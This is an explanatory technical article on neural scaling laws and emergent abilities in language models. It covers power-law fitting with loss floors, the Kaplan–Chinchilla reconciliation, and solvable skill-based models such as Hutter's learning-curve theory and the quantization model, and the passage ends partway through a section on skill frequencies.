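# Solvable models of emergence and neural scaling laws, and when to expect power-law improvement

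## Power laws, sudden abilities and what a solvable model is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned on example data during training. Neural scaling laws are observed relationships between a network's average error and the resources used to build it: the number of parameters (N), the amount of training data (D), the training time in steps (T) and the total computation (C). In many families of networks, the error falls smoothly as these resources grow, and over wide ranges the fall fits a simple formula called a power law. Developers rely on this to plan large training runs from measurements on small ones. Emergence is a second observation, which seems at odds with this smooth improvement: a single ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, can be absent from a series of increasingly large models and then appear within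 one or two further increases in size.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts smooth improvement in language models' average error with sudden improvement on particular tasks. Average error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes over several orders of magnitude in scale. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose abruptly. Every version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion.

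Their explanation is that any one task is a tiny part of what a language model outputs, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall average barely moves. Suppose, for example, that one token (a word or piece of a word) in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that the error on those tokens drops from 5 units to 0.5. The average error over all text then falls by only 0.0000045 units. Sudden abilities are therefore compatible with smooth average improvement, but this doesn't explain why the average should follow a power law rather than some other smooth curve, or predict when a model will learn to add. Solvable models are attempts to answer both questions.

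### Loss, excess loss and the exponent

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are, averaged over examples. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the usual form of its dependence on model size:

$$L(N) \approx L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss floor, the loss that remains however large the network gets. $N_c$ is a constant that depends on the kind of network and the task, and $a$ is the exponent. The same form holds for D, with its own constant and exponent. Each version assumes that the other resources are plentiful, so the one in the formula is the bottleneck.

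Only the second term, the excess loss, follows a power law. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies it by the same factor, $2^{-a}$. Halving it takes $2^{1/a}$ times as much of the resource, which is 4 times as much when $a = 0.5$ and 32 times as much when $a = 0.2$.

| Exponent | Fall in excess loss per doubling | Resource needed to halve it | Resource needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |
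| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 13% | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

When loss has a floor, progress can appear to slow even though the exponent is constant, because the power law applies only to the excess loss above the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.5, the current loss is 2.5 and the exponent is 0.2. Multiplying the resource by 32 halves the excess, which brings the total loss to 2.0, and multiplying it by 32 again brings the total to 1.75. The total falls by 20% and then by 12.5%, while the excess halves both times.

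Many theoretical models measure compute as $C = N \times T$. In online training, where the network sees each example once, D grows in proportion to T, so C is proportional to N times D. Suppose the excess loss is the sum of one term falling as $N^{-a_N}$ and another falling as $D^{-a_D}$. Increasing only N or only D leaves the other term unchanged. The compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for a given C, keeps the two terms in a fixed proportion. Lavie and colleagues show that this requires N to grow as $C^{a_D/(a_N+a_D)}$ and D as $C^{a_N/(a_N+a_D)}$. The excess loss then falls with compute at an exponent of $a_N a_D/(a_N+a_D)$, which is smaller than either $a_N$ or $a_D$. If both are 0.4, the compute exponent is 0.2, so interpreting a reported exponent requires knowing which resource it refers to.

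### How training lowers the loss

Training usually starts from random parameters, written together as $\theta$, and repeats one operation. The procedure computes the gradient of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

This is gradient descent, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Large networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step instead of the full data. Theorists often let $\eta$ shrink towards zero, so that the steps merge into continuous motion, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L$. They call this gradient flow, and use it because differential equations are often easier to solve than long chains of steps.

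Mean squared error, one of two losses that recur in the theory, is the average squared difference between target and output, usually multiplied by one half. With that factor, its slope with respect to the output is the remaining error, which keeps the equations short.

Language models need something else, because their output is a probability for each possible next token. The network first produces a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

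$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy is the average over the text of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is that token's probability $p_i$, or $p_i - 1$ for the correct token, so the slopes shrink as the correct token's probability approaches one but never reach zero. Text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so average cross-entropy has a floor above zero, which is the entropy of the text. Ganguli and colleagues noted that this floor is hard to estimate in advance.

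### What counts as emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Later work on language models usually starts from this definition. On a plot against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it. Scale here means training compute or parameter count N. The paper doesn't plot scores against dataset size D because many model families of the time used the same amount of data for every model size.

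They add that one could not have foreseen such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This rules out only extending the flat line of scores on the task itself. Some other measurement on the small models might still predict the ability. There is also a dispute over whether the choice of score produces the suddenness, an argument from 2023 that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates.

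The threshold for an ability also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 26 topics of the MMLU test as emerging in Gopher at 280 billion parameters, and 30 topics as emerging in Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, at 70 billion parameters and about the same training compute. Failure at the largest available size is also weak evidence that larger models will fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, a Google model without the architectural change they had proposed, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

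Abrupt change can also occur within a single training run, as T grows and N stays fixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined this in Pythia, a family of open language models, using ten random starting points at each size. Its "point of emergence" is the first training step at which the correct next token becomes the model's most likely output. The same capability emerged at widely different steps in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. This affects how to read the 2022 plots. When researchers compare models of several sizes after equal training, the larger ones are more likely to have passed their point of emergence, so a plot against N shows a jump even where a smaller model would have gained the capability with more steps.

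Sometimes a small model cannot learn an ability however long it trains. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. On a plot against model size, such an ability can look identical to one that small models would learn with more training, but the two cases call for different forecasts.

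The remaining axis is the amount of training data. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on a set of parity puzzles. The answer to each puzzle depends on whether three particular positions in a string of bits hold an odd or even number of ones, and the network has to find out which positions matter. It learned to solve a puzzle once the training set held roughly 800 examples of it, and improved little with fewer.

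The make-up of the training data can matter as much as its amount, but averaging over training runs can hide how it affects individual models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) varied the share of training sentences that favour a rule based on grammatical structure over one based on word order. At a share of 10%, average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences jumped from near 0% to 80%. Individual runs had split into two groups, one at 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. A jump in average accuracy may therefore reflect a change in how many runs succeed, and someone who trains one large model sees the result of only one run.

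### What a solvable model can establish

A model of learning is solvable when its learning curve has a formula, derived from stated assumptions, so that nobody has to run the training to know the outcome. The smallest example has one parameter $w$, a target value $w^*$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(w-w^*)^2$, where $\lambda$ fixes how steep the loss is. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the target by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $t$ steps the loss is therefore

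$$L_t = L_0\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}$$

With a small learning rate, this falls by a constant factor per step. A power law falls by a constant factor each time the number of steps doubles, which is far slower in the long run. A single parameter of this type therefore can never produce a power law, but many of them together can if their values of $\lambda$ are suitably spread.

The richer model of Nam and colleagues assumes that a task consists of non-overlapping skills, and that the $k$-th most frequent skill appears with probability $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where α is the tail exponent. The correct function for every skill is built in, so training only has to increase each function's strength, which is the product of two parameters. Gradient flow then gives an S-shaped learning curve for each skill and a power law for the total loss.

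For the parity puzzles, the assumptions about the data hold by construction. The assumption about the network is false, because a real network starts without any parity function and has to discover each one. To allow for this, the researchers slowed the model's learning by a factor of 22, a constant they fitted to a network trained on a single skill. The corrected formula then predicted when each of five skills would appear in a two-layer network. It was less accurate at the end of each curve, where the real network took longer than predicted to perfect a skill because several neurons contributed to it at different speeds. Only a comparison with a trained network could show which predictions the false assumption would harm.

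A derivation of this type proves that if skills are separate, their frequencies follow a power law and training works as described, then the loss falls as a power law. Whether these assumptions hold in a large language model has to be tested separately. Seeing a power law there is weak evidence for them, because quite different assumptions lead to the same curve. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write "We still do not know" about why loss follows a power law and what determines the exponent. They list candidate explanations based on the dimension of the data, the way networks pack many features into few neurons, and power laws hidden in the task, and add that architecture and optimiser may play a part.

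A model deserves more trust when it rules out some possible results. In the model by Nam and colleagues, the number α determines every scaling exponent. The exponent is α for model size and α/(α+1) for both data and training time, so if the measured exponent for size is 0.3, the exponent for data has to be about 0.23. A network with exponents of 0.3 for size and 0.4 for data would violate at least one of the model's assumptions, even if both log-log plots were perfectly straight.

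Solvable models also suggest what to look for in real networks, which Simon and colleagues regard as their main use. Deep linear networks, which stack several layers with no nonlinear step between them, learn the strongest components of a task first and the weaker ones later, and experimenters have found much the same behaviour in ordinary networks. Linearised networks, which approximate a network by its behaviour near its starting parameters, are just as tractable, but they often overstate how much data a real network needs because they leave out feature learning, the change in a network's internal representation during training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore asks of every theory which quantity it controls, under which assumptions, and what it leaves out.

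Judging whether a system will keep improving, and whether a particular ability will improve suddenly, therefore requires answering four questions. Their order matters because a wrong answer to an early question makes the later answers unreliable.

1. Is the curve a power law at all? The language-model fits of 2020 and 2022 made the form familiar, but Lavie and colleagues warn that the form itself may be an artefact of fits with too little freedom.
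2. What produces it? Without some answer, an extrapolation rests on the past regularity alone.
3. What could change it? The exponent can depend on how developers prepare the data and on whether the network learns features, so a new method may bend a line that more computing power would only have extended.
4. What follows for one ability? Possibly very little. The total loss can stay on its line while addition goes from 8% to 80%, and a forecast for addition needs information about addition.

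## Checking that a measured curve is a power law

Only the excess loss follows a power law, so the total loss bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Checking for a power law therefore means fitting a curve that includes a floor and looking for signs that the fit is wrong. A reasonable procedure has five steps.

1. Vary one resource $x$ over as wide a range as the budget allows, and keep the others plentiful. Tune the learning rate and other settings at each size, since badly tuned small models distort the curve.
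2. Fit $L(x) = L_\infty + c\,x^{-a}$, estimating the floor, the constant and the exponent together.
3. Fit rival curves to the same measurements and compare the errors.
4. Repeat the fit without the smallest runs, then without the largest, and see whether $a$ moves.
5. Predict the loss of runs larger than any in the fit, then train them and compare.

### What goes wrong without a floor

Suppose the true law is $L = 1 + 10x^{-0.5}$, and we draw a straight line on a log-log plot through the measurements at $x = 100$ and $x = 10{,}000$.

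| $x$ | True loss | Excess loss | Loss on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

The line has a slope of $\ln(2.0/1.1)/\ln 100$, or about 0.13, but the true exponent is 0.5. It also predicts a loss of 0.61 at one million, well below the floor. A measurement at $x = 1{,}000$ would reveal the mistake, because the line is off by 0.16 there.

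A slightly wrong floor also distorts the exponent. Subtracting 0.9 instead of 1 from the losses at $x = 100$ and $x = 10{,}000$ gives an exponent of 0.37, and subtracting 1.05 gives 0.64. Step 2 therefore estimates all three numbers together.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same problem in real measurements. They fitted curves with and without a floor to the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold. They warn that, in practice, this omission can understate an exponent by a factor of more than two.

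They also compared each power law with an exponential curve, $L = L_\infty + b\,e^{-cx}$. For loss against D, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller in every dataset they studied, including artificial text generated by random walks on graphs. For loss against N, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. But this is a weak test, because an exponential approaches its floor so quickly that it can hardly describe steady improvement over several orders of magnitude. A power law whose exponent slowly drifts is much harder to rule out, especially since the fitted exponents usually depended on which range of runs went into the fit. The published confidence intervals don't include that uncertainty.

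### The Kaplan and Hoffmann laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws with no floor to transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Total loss fell with an exponent of 0.076 in N, 0.095 in D and 0.050 in compute. They recognised that the trends had to level off, but saw no sign of this in their data. From the same experiments they concluded that the compute-optimal model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the data as only $C^{0.27}$. By that rule, ten times the compute should go into a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times as much text.

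Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and added a floor:

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{a_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{a_D}}$$

They estimated the best model size in three ways. Taking the lowest loss reached at each compute level, across all training curves, gave growth as $C^{0.50}$. Fixing the compute, varying the model size and fitting a parabola to find the minimum gave $C^{0.49}$. Fitting the formula gave $C^{0.46}$. All three imply that N and D should grow at roughly the same rate. (The parabola method has a weakness of its own. At fixed compute, the formula gives a lopsided valley unless $a_N$ and $a_D$ are equal, whereas a parabola is symmetric, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in such fits.)

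Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher. This larger run tested their advice on how to split compute between parameters and data. Their split could have outperformed Gopher's even if the loss did not follow an exact power law.

Hoffmann's exponent for N was 0.34, while Kaplan's was 0.076. Most of the gap arises because Kaplan's formula has no floor. If Hoffmann's formula is evaluated with unlimited data, a straight log-log line from 100 million to 1 billion parameters has a slope of about 0.08.

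### Why they disagreed about model size

The disagreement over the model-size exponent, 0.73 against 0.50, took longer to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team had not matched to the length of each run. Two papers from 2024 found other causes.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to a difference in how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave cleaner trends. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's. Pearce and Song computed losses from Hoffmann's formula, counted parameters as Kaplan had, used Kaplan's range of model sizes and recovered an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models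 and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows.

| Cumulative change to the experiment | Exponent for model size |
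|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models needed extra data to complete it. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann had suspected as the cause, made little difference.

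The two accounts differ on how much parameter counting matters, partly because they start from different values of Kaplan's exponent. Porian and colleagues started from the raw value of 0.88, which they reproduced, while the other account started from 0.73, the value after Kaplan's own correction for batch size. Barkeshli and colleagues later reproduced most of the disagreement in two-layer transformers by changing only whether N included the embeddings, and suggested that the other factors may matter more in deeper models.

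Hoffmann's fit also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula to 240 of them.

| | $L_\infty$ | $a_N$ | $a_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The early stop also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would require about 600,000 training runs. Rounding $a_D$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print also inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected formula implies an optimal ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the original fit implied about 70.

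The advice to grow N and D together has therefore held up better than the exponents it was based on. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that 0.28 and 0.37 are both close to one third, the value their theory predicts. But the estimates are so unstable that agreement to within about 0.05 is weak support for any particular theory.

### One formula for two resources

In Hoffmann's formula, the loss added by having too few parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this on the recovered Chinchilla data by fitting a separate curve in $D$ for each model size. The mean squared error fell from $4.77 \times 10^{-4}$ with the joint formula to $7.76 \times 10^{-5}$. Separate curves have many more adjustable numbers, so some improvement was inevitable. But a small neural network fitted to the losses also nearly halved the joint formula's error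 on held-out runs, which extra flexibility alone does not guarantee. The separate exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so a single $a_D$ leaves out a good deal of variation.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, located the joint formula's errors where N and D are badly out of proportion, such as a small model trained on a great deal of text. They added one number, $k$, which couples the two resources much as a joint formula of Kaplan's had done:

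$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{a_D}}\right)^{k}$$

Setting $k = 1$ recovers Hoffmann's formula. With plentiful data, the excess loss falls as a power of $N$ with exponent $k\,a_N$, so the values of $a_N$ from the two formulas are not comparable.

They tested both formulas on runs kept out of the fit. On Farseer, a dataset of 404 runs, adding the coupling reduced the average error from 1.48% to 0.47% for larger models and from 1.98% to 0.88% for larger amounts of data. It barely helped on Farseer runs well beyond the fitted range in both N and D, where the error fell from 2.46% to 2.31%. On their own set of runs, it reduced the error in that range from 5.17% to 0.70%, but there were only three such runs.

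These percentages look small because the floor makes up most of the total loss. At a loss of 2.5 with a floor of 1.7, a 2% error in the total is an error of about 6% in the excess over the floor. If the excess falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.18, as the refitted Chinchilla formula implies, reducing it by 6% takes about 40% more compute.

### How a power law fails

One can check a
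 curve by subtracting the fitted floor and computing the exponent separately for each pair of neighbouring measurements. In a true power law, these local exponents differ only by noise. If they fall steadily as the resource grows, the fitted floor may be too low, or a slower-falling source of error may be starting to dominate. Adding power laws together can only make the local exponent fall, so a rising one points to a floor set too high or a real change in how the network learns.

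Counting the resource wrongly also makes the exponent drift. In Pearce and Song's analysis, the exponent for the best model size starts near 0.76 for very small models, rises briefly at around 10 million non-embedding parameters and then declines to 0.51, although the way the networks learn does not change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately miscounted the parameters in the Chinchilla data. Multiplying every count by the same factor left the exponent $a_N$ almost unchanged, but adding a constant to every count moved it from 0.199 to 0.481 as the constant went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, because a constant changes small models' counts proportionally far more than large ones'.

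A second bottleneck can make the loss level off above the true floor, $L_\infty$. If N grows while D stays fixed, the loss approaches $L_\infty + B/D^{a_D}$. With the refitted Chinchilla numbers, this limit is 2.28 for 10 billion tokens and 1.90 for a trillion, while $L_\infty$ is 1.82. Repeating the experiment with more data distinguishes the two cases, because the plateau will drop only if data was limiting the loss.

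Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. Their recipe increased data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would drop below the lowest loss possible under their data law. They estimated that the two laws crossed at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, or $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws had to break down at or before that point. Two years later, Chinchilla's training run used about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

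Sometimes the slope changes over a fairly short range and then settles at a new value. This is a broken power law, and one way to write it is

$$L(x) - L_\infty = c\,x^{-a_1}\left[1 + \left(\frac{x}{x_b}\right)^{1/s}\right]^{-s(a_2-a_1)}$$

The exponent is $a_1$ well below the break at $x_b$ and $a_2$ well above it, and $s$ sets how gradual the change is. Kaplan's compute curve has a visible lump where the best networks go from one layer to two, and the team excluded one-layer networks from the fit. Excluding them is defensible when the purpose is to forecast deep networks, but it requires data from both sides of the lump. If the break is sharp, runs below $x_b$ give almost no information about where the break is or how the curve behaves after it.

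Nearly any smooth curve looks like a power law over a narrow range. In the earlier example, a straight line fitted on log-log axes between $x = 100$ and $x = 200$ misses the true loss by only 0.4% in the middle, an error that ordinary variation between runs could hide. But when extended to $x = 10{,}000$, the line predicts a loss of 0.70, while the true loss is 1.10.

The runs can also cover too narrow a range of tokens per parameter. If every run uses the same ratio, and $a_N$ and $a_D$ are similar, the two terms of Hoffmann's formula rise and fall together and no fit can separate them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs at one ratio and tested them at others. Hoffmann's formula reached an average $R^2$ of 0.78, where 1 is perfect prediction, and Kaplan's reached 0.50.

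Even when the measurements cover a wide range, fits that match them well can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of runs, then searched for other values of the five numbers in Hoffmann's formula that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits disagreed by a factor of between 14 and 146 about the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this disagreement arose because the standard method had missed the best fit, but better optimisation doesn't necessarily remove it. On synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible error still disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting the highest and lowest loss that any near-best fit predicts at the target scale. These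 limits assume that the formula holds, so the real loss could still fall outside them if the curve breaks beyond the measured range.

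## Adding up many skills: which mixtures give a power law

A fitted curve can show that a loss follows a power law over the measured range, but not why. One possible explanation is that some skills are needed much more often in the data than others, so a network learns the common ones early and the rare ones late. Its remaining excess loss then comes from the skills it still lacks. Whether that total follows a power law depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common skill to the rarest.

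### The sum over unlearned skills

Suppose that every example needs exactly one skill, and needs skill $k$ with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. An example costs a loss of $b$ if the network lacks the skill and a smaller loss of $a$ if it has it. A network with the $n$ commonest skills therefore has the loss

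$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity, which is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. The loss floor is $a$, and the excess loss comes from the tail of the frequency list. The model learns each skill all at once, but the excess loss still follows a power law in $n$ because learning a single rare skill removes very little of it.

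Relating $n$ to a resource requires a further assumption about what limits learning. If every skill uses $c$ parameters, a network has room for $n = N/c$ skills and the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If every skill instead takes $\tau$ examples to learn, the rarest skill learned appears $\tau$ times in the data, so $D p_n = \tau$. Then $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Training time gives the same exponent as data if the number of steps needed to learn skill $k$ is proportional to $1/p_k$.

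With α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for N and one third for D. The table assumes 1,000 parameters and 100 examples per skill, both invented figures.

| Skills learned | How often the data needs the last one | Excess loss left, as a share of $b-a$ | Parameters | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 7.7% | 100,000 | 261,000 |
| 400 | 1 in 21,000 | 3.8% | 400,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1,600 | 1 in 167,000 | 1.9% | 1.6 million | 16.7 million |
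| 6,400 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.0% | 6.4 million | 134 million |

Each row has four times as many skills as the one above and half the excess loss. Moving down one row takes four times the parameters but eight times the data, because the 400th skill is eight times rarer than the 100th. Different invented figures would shift the curves sideways but leave both exponents the same.

The best use of compute follows from the same reasoning. Nam and colleagues prove for their version of the model that training should last just long enough to learn the last skill the network has room for. The training time T then grows as $N^{\alpha+1}$, so compute ($N \times T$) grows as $N^{\alpha+2}$ and the excess loss falls as $C^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$. For α = 0.5, the compute exponent is only 0.2.

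### Hutter's learning-curve theory

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derived the data exponent from a very simple learner, to explain why the measured exponents for neural networks were often below one half. A model with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically approaches its best loss as $D^{-1/2}$ or $D^{-1}$, whatever the task. Hutter conjectured that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something left to learn.

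His learner stores every item it sees together with its label, and looks the label up when the item returns. It makes an error only on an item it has never seen. Item $k$ is still unseen after $D$ examples with probability $(1-p_k)^D$, so the expected error on the next example is

$$E(D) = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^D$$

Every term in this sum falls exponentially with $D$, but at very different rates. For any given $D$, most of the error comes from items whose frequency is near $1/D$, because much more common items have almost certainly been seen already and much rarer ones seldom appear in a test. As $D$ grows, the items responsible for most of the error become rarer. If the frequencies follow the power law above, the total falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, which is the earlier result for skills that take one example each. Hutter's simulations with α = 1 and α = 0.1 gave exponents close to the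 predicted 0.5 and 0.09.

This is an average over many runs, and single runs are noisy. The learner is either right or wrong on the next item, so when the expected error is 1%, the standard deviation of a single run's error is about 10%. Averaging the error over the whole run so far gives a much smoother curve with the same exponent. Randomly wrong labels would add a loss floor and, with squared error, a term proportional to $1/D$, but the power law from rare items would remain.

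A lookup table cannot generalise from one item to a similar one, and Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". A learner that generalises can have a learning curve of a different shape. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with networks trained on data that hidden, layered rules generate. The error of these networks depends on how many of the rules they can infer from their examples. Their learning curve is S-shaped, and experiments with deep convolutional networks confirmed this.

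### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the argument to model size and training time, and from lookup tables to neural networks. They call skills quanta and make three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems break up into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill. A network either has one or lacks it, and its loss depends on which ones it has.
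2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in that order. Scaling up adds further skills from the same list.
3. The frequencies with which the data uses the skills follow a power law.

Without the second hypothesis, a larger network might have different skills from a smaller one instead of additional ones, so the number of skills learned would not determine the loss. Michaud and colleagues consider the first hypothesis the riskiest, and a later section examines the evidence for it in language models.

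Their derivation also assumes that every skill reduces the loss by the same amount on the examples that use it. This may fail for language. Before it learns a skill, a model might give the right token a probability equal to its overall frequency $p_k$. The loss is then $-\ln p_k$, which is larger for rarer tokens, and the excess loss gains a term proportional to $n^{-\alpha}\ln n$. For α = 0.5, the local exponent is about 0.40 after 1,000 skills and 0.44 after a million, so the log-log plot looks nearly straight but its slope is shallower than α implies. If each skill instead multiplies the probability of the right token by the same factor, every skill reduces the loss equally and the exponent is exactly α.

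In this model, N and D each limit how many skills a network can learn, and the tighter limit applies. The excess loss is therefore the larger of two power laws, whereas Hoffmann's formula adds them. In practice, larger networks also learn more from the same data, an effect that Michaud and colleagues say their model leaves out.

### Multitask sparse parity

To test the argument on real networks, Michaud and colleagues designed a task that satisfies the hypotheses about the data by construction. Each input is a string of control bits followed by random task bits. There is one control bit per subtask, and exactly one is on, which marks the subtask to solve. Each subtask is one of the parity puzzles described earlier, with its own fixed set of positions among the task bits. For example, if subtask 2 uses positions 2, 7 and 9, and these contain 1, 0 and 1, the answer is even.

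The main experiment had 500 subtasks, each depending on three of the 100 task bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose those three bits. Subtask $k$ appeared with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so α was 0.4.

The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. In the experiments on model size and training time, the researchers generated fresh examples throughout training. In the experiment on data, they used fixed training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, made several passes over each and measured each network at its lowest test loss. In all three experiments, the average loss fell approximately as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed near its starting value and then dropped. The exponents agreed less well with the theory.

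| Resource | Predicted exponent | Prediction for α = 0.4 | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size N | α | 0.40 | Below α when α is small, above it when α is large |
| Training time T | α/(α+1) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Data D | α/(α+1) | 0.29 | Well above the prediction when α is small |

Rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$. Putting this into the derivation raises the predicted exponent for training time from 0.29 to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. Having only 500 subtasks probably explains some of the rest, because the loss falls faster than a power law when few subtasks are left to learn.

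In the data experiments, the test loss reached its minimum before the networks had learned all the subtasks they eventually would. When Michaud and colleagues also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the number grew roughly as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, as predicted. So the theory was roughly right about how many skills could be learned from the data, but wrong about how that number translates into loss. For model size, they suggest that extra neurons make training easier as well as adding capacity.

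The theory explains how a smooth curve can be the sum of many separate jumps, but its exponent for training time was wrong by more than half on a task built to suit it. This makes it risky to infer α from a language model's measured exponent.

The model's fixed relation between the exponents for model size and data can be roughly checked against language models. Hoffmann's published values of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data looked encouraging in 2023, since the model predicts 0.25 for data. But Michaud and colleagues judged the evidence across studies too messy to settle whether the relation holds. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues later raised the data exponent to 0.37, where the model would predict 0.26. If the refit is right, at least one of the model's assumptions fails for language models.

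### Changing the frequencies

Suppose there are $K$ equally common skills, and each takes one example to learn. Hutter's formula then gives an excess loss after $D$ examples proportional to $(1-1/K)^D$, or about $e^{-D/K}$. With 1,000 skills, 37% of the excess is left after 1,000 examples, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. The loss falls linearly with model size, because every skill contributes equally to it.

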